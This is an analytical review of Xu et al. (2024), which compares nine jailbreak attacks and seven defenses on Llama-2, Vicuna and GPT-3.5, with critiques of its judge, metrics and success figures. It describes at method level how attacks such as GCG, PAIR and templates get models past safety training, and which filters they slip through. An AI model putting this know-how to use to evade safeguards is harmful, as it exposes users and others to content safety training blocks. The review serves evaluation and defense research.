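# Xu et al. (2024), a comparative study of jailbreak attacks and defenses for language models

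## What the study tested and why

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change of settings, that gets a model to produce content it would normally refuse. By early 2024, researchers had published some twenty jailbreak methods and about half as many defenses, mostly in separate papers with different models and test questions. Xu et al. (2024) set out to test attacks and defenses against each other in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*. They tried nine attacks on three models, then tested seven defenses on the prompts that had worked.

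### Safety training and how it fails

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This stage, called pretraining, does not teach it to refuse requests. Safety training comes afterwards, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Demystifying LLM Attacks And Defense* (Xu, 2024), a master's thesis from the same project, describes RLHF in three steps.

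First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers fine-tune the language model on them. Next, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as r₁ − r₂ grows. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This step's objective also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model and a bonus for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Training therefore combines several goals, and the reward itself can reflect both helpfulness and safety if raters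 prefer answers with both qualities.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. This definition is slightly too narrow here, because one of the nine attacks changes the model's text-generation settings instead of the prompt. It does fit well in requiring only that the answer be on topic, since nobody checks whether the answer is accurate.

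Xu and colleagues say researchers still debate why jailbreaks work, and they borrow two explanations from a single earlier work. The first is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs, such as text in an unusual encoding, well enough to act on them without having learned to refuse them. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing would conflict with the first two goals.

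Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from them and then removing the part that was supposed to matter. One attack on GPT-4 dictated the form of the reply. When they inverted its instructions, it drew no forbidden behavior on any prompt in the dataset. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on all 32 prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and on more than 96% of all the prompts they evaluated. The inversion experiment is good evidence for competing objectives because it isolates the cause. The explanation based on mismatched generalization rests on a guess about what the companies' safety data left out, and Wei and colleagues use the words "likely" and "plausible" when they make it.

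If Wei and colleagues are right, larger models will not solve the problem by themselves, because scaling leaves the conflict between objectives in place and may add abilities that safety training does not cover. They conclude that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, or attackers will exploit abilities that the mechanism cannot handle. By that reasoning, the simple filters among the seven defenses should be vulnerable.

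The question is still open. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two factors a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalization and proposes that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined.

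(A warning for anyone who opens the paper at this point: its background section defines "benign content" as morally or ethically inappropriate responses, which is the reverse of what the authors mean. The thesis repeats the slip. In the experiments, benign means harmless.)

### The gap, and the claim to be first

Xu and colleagues objected that researchers were comparing attacks on models that had no protection beyond their initial safety training, while the people who proposed defenses had tested them against only a few attacks. Readers therefore could not tell which attacks would succeed against a defense, or which defenses would work against attacks their inventors had not considered. Attack papers of the time were also hard to compare with one another. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, and found that one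 neglected setting, the number of tokens (word fragments) a model generates before the answer is scored, could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

The authors say their study is, to their knowledge, the first systematic evaluation of jailbreak attacks against defenses. They name two similar works, HarmBench and EasyJailbreak, but say neither evaluated its attacks on defense techniques.

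This is correct for *EasyJailbreak*, in which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a software framework and used it to run 11 attacks on 10 models with no added defenses. Their paper appeared in March 2024, a month after the first version of Xu et al.'s study, so the comparison must come from a later revision of the study.

The statement needs a qualification for HarmBench, which did test a defense against many attacks. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, including one they had hardened using a method they call R2D2. They fine-tuned this model against a pool of attack prompts that an automated attacker kept updating. GCG, the attack used in training, succeeded against the hardened model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The hardened model resisted every attack better than its unhardened counterpart, though the improvement was smaller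 for attacks that did not resemble GCG. HarmBench did not test system-level defenses, which add filters or other checks around an unchanged model. All seven defenses in the study by Xu and colleagues are of that kind.

They also do not cite a counterexample, in which another group was already testing attacks against defenses on a fairly large scale. *SafeDecoding*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024; a different Xu, at the University of Washington), came out in the same month, February 2024, and ran six attacks on five models to compare a new defense with six existing ones. Four of the six attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception) are also among the nine in this study.

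The claim to be first holds in a narrower form. The SafeDecoding team was promoting its own method and used only open models. Zihao Xu's group had no defense of its own in the comparison, included a closed commercial model, and tested off-the-shelf tools alongside academic methods, which makes the study useful whether or not it was first.

### Questions, versions and models

The study's two research questions are how effective jailbreak attacks are across various large language models and how well defenses protect different models against those attacks. The paper calls the models in the first question "unprotected", but they had all been through whatever training their developers gave them.

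Xu and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2024 under the title *LLM Jailbreak Attack versus Defense Techniques* and gave it its present title in a May revision. The final version appeared in August 2024 in the *Findings* volume of that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), pages 7432 to 7449.

On 18 June 2024, Zihao Xu defended the master's thesis at Delft, with Picek and Li among the supervisors. According to a note in the thesis, it includes a paraphrase of the paper made with the help of Grammarly and DeepL. The thesis is often plainer than the paper, but it is not an independent check on the results. The paraphrase also introduced at least one error: the introduction calls the gradient-based attacks "black-box", although they need access to the model's internals. The paper is therefore the better source for quoting the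 findings. Xu also adds a third research question, not in the paper, about a new attack that optimizes the model's input directly.

The three models were these:

- Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters
- Vicuna-v1.5-7b, a version of Llama that the group LMSYS fine-tuned on conversations users had shared
- GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, OpenAI's commercial model, which outsiders can reach only through the company's interface

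Xu et al. chose Llama, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because other security researchers used them heavily. Attacks that need access to a model's internals can run on Llama and Vicuna but not on GPT-3.5.

The study did not target GPT-4 because querying it was too expensive. Early tests on GPT-3.5 had already taken 79,314 queries, and GPT-4 cost $0.01 per 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a query, the same number of queries would cost roughly $800, which may well be a large sum for a master's project, though not for a laboratory. GPT-4 appears in the study only as a candidate judge, a model that decides whether a response is harmful, and the authors preferred a smaller classifier for that job.

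The omission probably matters quite a lot. When Zhou and colleagues ran their 11 attacks on both models, the average success rate was 57% on GPT-3.5 and 33% on GPT-4, so one is a poor substitute for the other. The study also left out the 13-billion and 33-billion-parameter models. I expect that to matter less, because Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within a model family, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

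### Attacks and defenses

Xu and colleagues cataloged 21 published attacks and 11 published defenses and sorted each group into three classes. They selected popular methods with open source code. The costs in the table are the paper's rankings within each group, without prices or running times.

| Class | What it does and needs | Running cost | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative attack | Writes and revises prompts by automated search; needs many rounds and sometimes the model's internals | Highest | AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzz, GCG |
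| Template attack | Uses prompts or generation settings fixed in advance; needs no internals | Middle, because the prompts are long | Jailbroken, 77 templates, DeepInception, Parameters |
| Training-gaps attack | Exploits inputs that safety training missed; needs insight into the particular model | Lowest | None |
| Self-processing defense | Relies on the model to police itself; needs no outside help | Lowest, with one exception | None |
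| Additional-helper defense | Needs a second model or an extra algorithm to check for harm | Middle | Bergeron, Baseline |
| Input-permutation defense | Alters the prompt and checks the results; needs repeated calls to the model | Highest | RA-LLM, SmoothLLM |

This classification does not cover the other three defenses: the open-source tools Aegis and LLM Guard, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text.

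The attacks also differ, independently of their class, in whether they need access to the model's internals. The two white-box attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, do. GCG follows the model's gradients, and AutoDAN scores candidate prompts by the model's loss. The remaining seven need no such access, and the paper labels them "universal". This label can mislead because it refers only to access, not to how many models or questions an attack works on.

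Two of the template attacks came from earlier work connected to the study. Jailbroken is the set of 29 templates and combinations from Wei and colleagues, whose work also supplied the theory. The 77 templates come from a 2023 collection by a group that included Liu, Deng and Li, three of the five people behind the study. The study's group had no defense to promote, but it did have an attack in the comparison, and that attack did well. The paper gives the size of the collection as 77 in one place and 78 in most others. The correct figure is 77, because the paper reports 23,100 attempts, which is 60 questions times 5 repetitions times 77 templates.

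The empty cells in the table are a bigger limitation. The paper lists three training-gaps attacks, two of which rely on languages with little training data, but it tests none of them and gives no specific reason. Jailbroken, which the paper classes as a template attack, partly makes up for this because it includes encoded prompts that exploit the same weakness. Leaving out both language attacks is still a real loss. Zhou and colleagues tested one of them, and it belonged in the comparison because its success rate differed so sharply across the three models: 100% of questions with GPT-3.5, 94% with Vicuna 7B, and only 2% with Llama 2 7B.

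On the defense side, the authors do explain two exclusions. RAIN, a self-processing method in which the model evaluates its own output as it writes, took far too long to run. Certified filtering, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, did not scale. The study includes two other methods from certified filtering's class, input permutation, but it tests none of the five self-processing defenses in the catalog, and the paper gives no individual reason for omitting the four besides RAIN. The authors rank self-processing as usually needing the fewest resources to run and as the second best class at coping with different types of attack, so a developer with limited resources would probably want to try it first.

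## How the attacks were run and scored

The attack experiments used 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories: harmful content, adult content, illegal activity, fraud and deception, violating privacy, and unlawful practice. In the first version of the paper, *LLM Jailbreak Attack versus Defense Techniques*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) say they doubled an existing set of questions. They picked the additions by hand, drawing on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and on a jailbroken GPT model.

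The original half of the questions and the 77 templates came from the same 2023 work by some of the study's authors. This might give the templates a small advantage. Scoring the old and new questions separately would have shown whether it did, but Xu et al. published no such breakdown.

### Attempts per question

Xu and colleagues sent each fixed prompt five times per question. The 77 templates therefore had 385 tries per question, and DeepInception, with its single prompt, had five. Jailbroken had 150, which implies 30 prompts, but the paper's catalog lists 29. The extra one may be the plain question. The Parameters attack, which varies settings such as temperature (how random the model's word choices are), had 250 tries per question on the two open models and 615 on GPT-3.5.

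Xu and colleagues capped the five search attacks at 75 steps per question, where a step is one round of the algorithm, except for GCG on Llama. In the first version of the paper, they reported that GCG broke none of the 60 questions on Llama. They then raised its cap to 500 because, as Xu explains in the thesis, 75 steps were too few for most questions. GCG then broke 17 questions (28.33%), apparently because of the higher cap.

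The study scores these attempts in two ways:

- ASR = c / n, where c is the number of questions with at least one success and n is the number of questions, here 60
- Efficiency = q / o, where q is the number of successful attempts and o is the number of all attempts

Xu et al. say they used five repeats to reduce variability. Averaging the five results would do that, but ASR counts a question as broken if any attempt succeeds, so extra repeats can raise it but not lower it.

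Efficiency takes the number of tries into account, but its meaning varies somewhat between attacks. Xu et al. count either a single prompt or a single iteration as a try. A template attack sends finished prompts, whereas a search attack's early drafts count as failures. The rule for ending a search also affects efficiency. GPTFuzz averaged 5.1 successes per question on GPT-3.5 and 5.4 on Vicuna, so its searches probably continued until they had about five successes, though the paper does not mention such a rule.

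### The judge

Nobody was going to read 200,000 responses, so the authors trained a classifier to label them. (They put the total at 199,427. The attempts in their final tables add up to 212,716, and they do not explain the difference.)

Xu et al. first labeled a random sample of 1,068 responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the question. Refusals, harmful text on another subject, and replies that agreed to help but contained nothing harmful all counted as failures. This standard is sensible, and stricter than checking whether the model refused.

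The authors then compared several judges with the hand labels. Matching a list of refusal phrases agreed with the labels 78% of the time, a classifier called DistilBERT 81.9%, and GPT-4 87.4%. The best off-the-shelf judge was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, which agreed 90.1% of the time. The authors raised this to 92% by training it further on their hand-labeled responses, then used it to label the rest.

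The 92% figure may be too high. The paper and the thesis both describe training the classifier on the labeled sample, but neither describes keeping part of it back for testing. If the authors tested the classifier on responses it had trained on, the figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. The gain over the off-the-shelf version is small, about 20 responses out of 1,068. The authors checked another random sample by hand after the labeling but published no error rate for it.

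Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap, because the user zhx123 posted the finished classifier on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as *ftrobertallm*, with a 21-byte README and no labeled responses. Xu also warns that the classifier is tailored to this study's data, and did not reuse it for the new attack in the thesis.

The judge may not have been independent of GPTFuzz, one of the nine attacks. hubert233 released the off-the-shelf classifier in *GPTFuzz*, as part of that attack's official code. If the GPTFuzz runs used this classifier to decide which prompts to keep, the attack was optimizing for a classifier closely related to the judge that later scored it. The study does not report which classifier the runs used.

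Even if correct, the 92% accuracy would be hard to interpret because most responses were harmless. The judge labeled 31,870 of the 212,716 attempts (15%) as successes. If those labels are roughly right, a judge that labeled every response harmless would score about 85%. GPT-4 scores only slightly higher, and refusal matching scores lower.

The judge's errors also cannot be spread evenly. It labeled only 767 of 23,100 template attempts on Llama as successes, or 3.3%. An 8% false-positive rate would have produced about 1,800 successes from harmless replies alone, so the rate for this group must be lower. The judge's other errors must be missed successes or errors on other groups. A random sample of 1,068 would contain only about four harmful replies from Llama to the templates, too few to measure how often the judge misses them.

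Even a small error rate matters because one false positive is enough to count the attack on a question as successful. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, at random. With 385 tries per question, an attack that never worked would have an expected ASR of 1 − 0.995³⁸⁵, or about 85%. The reported ASR for the templates on Llama is 83.33%.

Random judging errors probably don't explain the 767 successes. Five of the 77 templates account for 296 of them, while random errors would have given each template about ten. But a judge can also make systematic errors, such as mistaking a certain style of role-play for harmful content, and those would cluster in particular templates too.

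*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much this can distort a ranking. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected ASR had the lowest after correction for false positives. It proposes collecting several flagged responses per question instead of stopping at the first. Xu and colleagues collected more than one flagged response for many questions, so their raw data would allow a stricter count.

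### Results on the three models

Each cell gives the ASR, then the efficiency, then the average number of attempts per question in brackets.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 100%, 17.92% (150) | 100%, 23.38% (150) | 100%, 10.83% (150) |
| 77 templates | 100%, 21.65% (385) | 100%, 56.97% (385) | 83.33%, 3.32% (385) |
| Parameters | 5%, 2.15% (615) | 90%, 20.33% (250) | 71.67%, 10.39% (250) |
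| DeepInception | 5%, 4.33% (5) | 10%, 10% (5) | 0%, 0% (5) |
| GPTFuzz | 100%, 18.72% (27) | 100%, 50.23% (11) | 43.33%, 1.67% (75) |
| PAIR | 80%, 6.85% (68) | 95%, 14.81% (45) | 73.33%, 2.77% (72) |
| TAP | 63.33%, 6.33% (72) | 83.33%, 12.78% (60) | 38.33%, 1.78% (74) |
| AutoDAN (white-box) | not run | 70%, 20.44% (21) | 13.33%, 1.39% (67) |
| GCG (white-box) | not run | 55%, 14.06% (15) | 28.33%, 0.44% (204) |

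Llama was clearly the hardest of the three models to jailbreak, even though Vicuna is built on it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's safety training, which seems plausible, but the study did not vary the training to test it.

The paper and the thesis give GCG's efficiency on Llama as 0.04%, but 54 successes in 12,262 attempts is 0.44%. The attack success rate of the Parameters attack on GPT-3.5 is also uncertain. The main results list three questions on which it succeeded, but the breakdown by category lists five, which would make the rate 8.33%.

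The breakdown also contradicts the first version's claim that harmful content and illegal activity were the hardest categories on all three models. With all attacks combined, unlawful practice had the fewest broken questions on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and harmful content had the fewest on Llama. The thesis adds unlawful practice to the list of hardest categories.

### How much of a score comes from trying more often

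On Llama, the 77 templates had a higher ASR than PAIR, breaking 50 questions (83.33%) to PAIR's 44 (73.33%). They also used more attempts, with 23,100 in total, or 385 per question, compared with 4,300 for PAIR, or about 72 per question. A single attempt was about as likely to succeed with either method, since efficiency was 3.32% for the templates and 2.77% for PAIR.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general formula for repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts, although the attack is no better. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the formula overstates the effect of repeated attempts here. With p at 3.32% and 385 attempts, it predicts at least one success on practically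 every question, but every attempt failed on ten of them.

The published counts do allow a rough estimate of what the templates would have scored with PAIR's budget. Suppose that 72 of the 385 tries for each question had been picked at random. The best case for the templates is that their 767 successes were spread evenly over the 50 broken questions, and the expected ASR is then about 80%. Any less even spread lowers it, and a moderately uneven one would put it below PAIR's 73.33%. (An attacker who already knew which templates worked best could do better than a random pick.)

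In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that attack success rates are comparable when they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities validly. Comparing a best-of-385 score with a best-of-72 score fails the first condition if the question is which method is better. The comparison may still be informative about what a patient attacker could achieve, since templates take little effort to send.

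Jailbroken's larger number of tries is unlikely to explain its lead. It succeeded on every question on Llama, and although it had roughly twice as many tries per question as PAIR, its efficiency was about four times PAIR's. Jailbroken is therefore better evidence than the 77 templates for the study's broader finding that template attacks work well.

The Parameters result is harder to interpret because part of it may come from repetition alone. In tests on 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single response stayed mostly flat as temperature rose, except at the highest temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times at one common default temperature. The ASR was 100% under refusal matching, and 50% when a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Xu and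 colleagues did not run a control that sent Llama 2 the plain question 50 times at fixed settings, so nobody can tell how much of the 71.67% comes from changing the settings.

The chat format around a prompt also affects the results. Using the same templates on Llama, Xu and colleagues measured an efficiency of 3.3% and an ASR of 83.33% in one format, and an efficiency of 13.94% and an ASR of 100% in another. Llama results from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both state the format.

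### Whether white-box attacks really do worse

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that white-box attacks underperform universal ones. This is surprising, since an attacker who can see inside a model should have an advantage.

The ASRs mostly support the claim. On Llama, the white-box attacks AutoDAN and GCG reached 13.33% and 28.33%, while every universal attack except DeepInception reached at least 38%. On Vicuna, AutoDAN and GCG did better, at 70% and 55%, but again only DeepInception scored below them. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which also use automated search, beat both white-box attacks on both models, so the difference is not just due to prewritten prompts.

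The efficiency results are less clear. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's efficiency is 20.44%, higher than PAIR (14.81%) and TAP (12.78%). DeepInception, which is also universal, is among the weakest attacks on all three models.

The attempt counts for the white-box attacks also do not fit the stated caps. AutoDAN failed on 18 Vicuna questions, which at 75 steps each would be 1,350 attempts, but the table records only 1,233 for all 60 questions. GCG failed on 43 Llama questions, which at 500 steps each would be 21,500 attempts, but the table records only 12,262. Either many searches ended early or the counts leave out some steps. If AutoDAN's failed searches on Vicuna ran to the cap, its efficiency there is at most 15.7%, which would still put it ahead of PAIR and TAP.

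The thesis states that GCG needed 204 iterations on average to jailbreak a question on Llama. That average is 12,262 iterations divided by all 60 questions, including the 43 that GCG never broke, so it doesn't measure how many iterations a successful jailbreak took.

AutoDAN's developers made significant changes to their code in February 2024, after the study's experiments had ended. Xu and colleagues say this may affect the results.

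To look for a cause, Xu et al. tracked AutoDAN's loss on one randomly chosen question. This loss guides the attack and measures how unlikely the model is to give the reply the attacker wants. On Vicuna, the loss fell quickly and the attack succeeded. On Llama, the loss ended lower, but the attack failed. This suggests that the loss is a poor guide to whether a safety-trained model will comply, which would weaken any attack that relies on it. But one question is weak evidence, and loss values from two different models are not directly comparable.

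The choice of judge may matter as much as any of this. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR and GCG on Llama 2 with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results with three judges. PAIR scored higher under refusal matching (88% to 34%) and a fine-tuned classifier (60% to 4%), but GCG scored higher under the Qwen3 judge (18% to 8%). AutoDAN scored poorly on Llama 2 under all three judges, which agrees with the earlier study. On Vicuna, it scored higher than PAIR under two of the three.

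DeepInception's low scores may also be partly due to the judge. In 150 cases across three models, the fine-tuned classifier counted no successes, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 (37.3%). Xu and colleagues also used a fine-tuned classifier, though a different one. DeepInception's answers are nested stories, which such classifiers may fail to recognize as harmful.

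## How the defenses were tested and which held up

To test the defenses, Xu and colleagues took the prompts that had jailbroken each undefended model and sent them again, unchanged, with one defense in place at a time. The prompt counts in the defense tables match the successes in the attack tables: 3,684 for Llama, 19,909 for Vicuna and 8,277 for GPT-3.5. The researchers also tried 805 harmless prompts to see how often each defense interfered with ordinary use.

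### How each defense decides

Bergeron (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adds a second language model that checks both the prompt and the first model's answer. The second model reads the incoming prompt and writes a short critique. If the critique identifies an attack, Bergeron attaches the critique to the prompt as a warning from the first model's "conscience". The second model then reviews the first model's answer, and if it finds something unsafe, the first model has to rewrite the answer. If the second model finds no problem, the prompt and answer go through unchanged. *LLM Jailbreak Attack-Defense Arena*, the code released with the study, uses Mistral, a small open model, as the default reviewer.

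The defense called Baseline in the study is a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt of n tokens it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, which should catch the strings of near-random characters that GCG produces.

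SmoothLLM and RA-LLM both rely on attack prompts being fragile. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that some kinds of random change to 10% of the characters in a GCG string cut its success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers with the majority label.

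If each of N altered copies independently gets a safe answer with probability α, and N is odd, the chance that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer is the sum of C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ over every t above N/2. With nine copies, that is about 98% when α is 80%, but only about 10% when α is 30%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. So voting helps when altering a prompt usually stops the attack, but it hurts when the attack usually still works, as may well be the case for several paragraphs of plain-English role-play with a few typos.

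RA-LLM, which Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, first sends the original prompt and stops if the model refuses. Otherwise it deletes a random portion of the tokens from several copies and looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of each reply. It needs only about ten tokens of each reply for this. If the share of refusals exceeds a fairly small threshold, RA-LLM rejects the request, and if not, it returns the original answer. (The study's catalog of defenses has these two the wrong way round: it credits RA-LLM with swapping characters and SmoothLLM with dropping tokens.)

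The other three are ready-made filters. OpenAI's Moderation API sorts text into categories of harmful content. LLM Guard, from Protect AI, and Aegis, from Automorphic, screen the text going into and out of a language model. Xu and colleagues do not say how Aegis and LLM Guard classify text, which settings they used, or whether the filters checked the model's answers as well as the prompts.

### What the scores measure

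The study has two main scores for defenses:

- Defense passing rate: DPR = f / m, where f is the number of harmful prompts that get past the defense and m is the number of harmful prompts sent
- Benign success rate: BSR = s / t, where s is the number of harmless prompts that the defense lets through and t is the number sent

A perfect defense would have a DPR of 0% and a BSR of 100%. Bergeron, SmoothLLM and RA-LLM do more than accept or reject a prompt, so Xu et al. also scored response quality for these three using AlpacaEval, an automated test that compares answers to harmless prompts with reference answers.

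Xu and colleagues define a pass as a harmful prompt that the defense classifies as harmless. This definition is clear for a simple filter but less so for Bergeron, which can flag a prompt and still answer it, and they do not explain how they applied it to warnings and rewritten answers. When Pisano and colleagues tested Bergeron with GPT-3.5 as both its first and second models, the second model flagged 83% of attacks, but 94% ended safely because the first model sometimes refused by itself. With Mistral in both roles, the second model flagged 79%, but only about 70% ended safely.

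The replays also lack a control that sends the same prompts again to the undefended model, which would have measured how often they fail by chance. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a prompt that works once can fail the next time. Each prompt entered the test set after a single success, and some would have failed on a second try with no defense at all. SmoothLLM, RA-LLM and Bergeron query the model again, so they probably get credit for some of those failures, while a filter that only reads the prompt does not. I expect the effect is largest on Llama, where successes were rarest.

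Replaying fixed prompts also does not measure how well a defense resists an attacker who adapts to it. Robey and colleagues list this resistance among the requirements for a good defense.

### Results on the three models

Each cell gives the average DPR published in the paper, then the BSR.

| Defense | Llama | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeron | 10.80%, 98.51% | 29.13%, 98.13% | 16.92%, 98.63% |
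| SmoothLLM | 33.86%, 93.79% | 65.21%, 89.06% | 64.64%, 94.16% |
| Perplexity filter | 34.80%, 69.07% | 41.54%, 75.52% | not run |
| RA-LLM | 38.12%, 88.45% | 40.64%, 75.52% | 47.96%, 83.35% |
| LLM Guard | 48.52%, 99.13% | 63.45%, 99.13% | 64.53%, 98.88% |
| Moderation API | 81.74%, 99.63% | 89.91%, 99.75% | 92.62%, 99.87% |
| Aegis | 0.00%, 0.00% | 0.62%, 0.74% | 0.62%, 0.00% |

Bergeron was the best defense on all three models by a wide margin, and it blocked fewer than 2% of harmless prompts. Aegis stopped almost every attack, but it also stopped every harmless prompt on two models and all but six on the third, so the authors left it out of their ranking. A filter that rejects everything may simply have been set up wrongly. (Its average on GPT-3.5 should be 0%, because it blocked all 8,277 prompts.)

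Pisano and colleagues had also found Bergeron effective. They wrote or collected 96 attack prompts of 15 types, and two team members read the answers. With the same model in both roles, the share of attacks that worked fell from 20.5% to 4.5% on GPT-4, from 47.5% to 6% on GPT-3.5, from 50.5% to 7% on Llama 2 7B, and from 72.5% to 29.5% on Mistral.

If Xu et al. kept the default settings, the closest match to their study is GPT-3.5 with Mistral as reviewer. In that setup, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 16%, about a third of its original level. In the study by Xu and colleagues, every prompt had worked before, and 16.92% still got through. The prompts and grading differ, but both results suggest that the defense stops most attacks and still lets a sizable share through.

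Bergeron's weaker result on Vicuna also fits the earlier tests. The second model can only warn the first, which has to act on the warning. Mistral, which had little safety training, often failed to do so, and Vicuna was the easiest of the study's three models to jailbreak.

Bergeron's high BSR probably depends on which model it uses as the reviewer. Pisano and colleagues wrote 96 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. Mistral wrongly flagged 7% of them, while Llama 2 flagged 85%. On ordinary exam questions, Mistral wrongly flagged 4% and Llama 2 flagged 95%. A false alarm does not always ruin the answer, but using Llama 2 as the reviewer would likely produce many needless warnings.

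### Which attacks each defense stopped

Several defenses besides Bergeron did well against particular attacks, so Xu and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that all the others either fail to stop jailbreaks or are too strict with harmless prompts.

LLM Guard blocked 83% to 90% of the template prompts, depending on the model, and nearly all of AutoDAN's, while letting about 99% of harmless prompts through. But it also let through 97% to 100% of the PAIR and TAP prompts, which read like ordinary requests, and at least 97% of the Parameters prompts on every model. The Parameters prompts are just the plain harmful questions, so LLM Guard seems to detect the style of a jailbreak and not the harm in the request.

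The Moderation API also let through more than 90% of the plain questions, so disguise cannot be the main reason it performed poorly. Many of the questions, such as those about fraud, may fall outside what the service looks for. Xu et al. instead attribute the poor performance to the variety of ways people can express harmful content.

SmoothLLM's results matched what the voting arithmetic predicts. It stopped every GCG prompt on Llama and 85% on Vicuna, but on Vicuna it let through 97% of AutoDAN's prompts, which are readable text. PAIR got past it 71% to 79% of the time. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character-level changes as effective against GCG and moderately robust against PAIR, but SmoothLLM did worse than that against PAIR in Xu et al.'s tests.

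RA-LLM also worked well against GCG, with a DPR of 0% on Llama and under 10% on Vicuna. Cao and colleagues had reported that it also cut the success of popular handwritten jailbreaks to around 10% or less, but Xu et al. did not reproduce that result. In their tests, the 77 templates got through 58% of the time on Llama, 42% on Vicuna and 15% on GPT-3.5.

As expected, the perplexity filter caught nearly all GCG prompts but missed at least 90% of PAIR's and about as many of TAP's. Surprisingly, it also blocked 97% of the template prompts on Llama and 87% on Vicuna, even though people had written them in ordinary language. This may be because it scored prompts in short stretches, and a long prompt has more chances to contain an odd one. The threshold was clearly strict, because the filter also blocked a quarter to a third of harmless prompts. Xu et al. did not run this filter on GPT-3.5 because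 it needs token probabilities that OpenAI's interface did not supply, but they could have computed perplexity with a separate open model.

The Parameters results warrant some caution for defenses that query the model again. On Llama, Bergeron, SmoothLLM and RA-LLM let through only 6% to 10% of the Parameters prompts, which make up 42% of the Llama test set. But Xu and colleagues do not report whether the repeat queries kept the altered settings. If those queries used normal settings, Llama would probably have refused most of these prompts anyway, because they are plain questions.

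### Recomputing the averages

The published averages give every attack equal weight, however many prompts it contributed. On Vicuna, DeepInception's 30 prompts count as much as the 13,161 template prompts. On Llama, DeepInception had no successful prompts to replay, and Xu et al. recorded the resulting 0/0 as 0%, which makes every defense look better than it should.

All figures in the following table are calculated from the paper's counts. The first column keeps equal weights but omits the 0/0. The other three columns pool all of a model's prompts, so each prompt counts once.

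| Defense | Llama, equal weights | Llama, pooled | Vicuna, pooled | GPT-3.5, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergeron | 12.2% | 8.0% | 28.4% | 8.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 38.1% | 20.7% | 61.1% | 49.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 39.2% | 49.4% | 34.3% | not run |
| RA-LLM | 42.9% | 24.5% | 38.0% | 25.6% |
| LLM Guard | 54.6% | 58.9% | 32.9% | 32.8% |
| Moderation API | 92.0% | 92.4% | 85.4% | 89.7% |

Bergeron ranks first under either method, so the study's main finding about defenses holds, but the order of the other defenses changes. On Vicuna, LLM Guard's DPR drops from 63.45% to 32.9%, which moves it ahead of both the perplexity filter and RA-LLM.

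Pooling is not necessarily fairer, because two thirds of the Vicuna prompts come from the 77 templates, partly because that attack had 385 tries per question. The pooled figure therefore mostly measures how well a defense handles templates. A developer who knows which attacks to expect would be better served by the results for those attacks.

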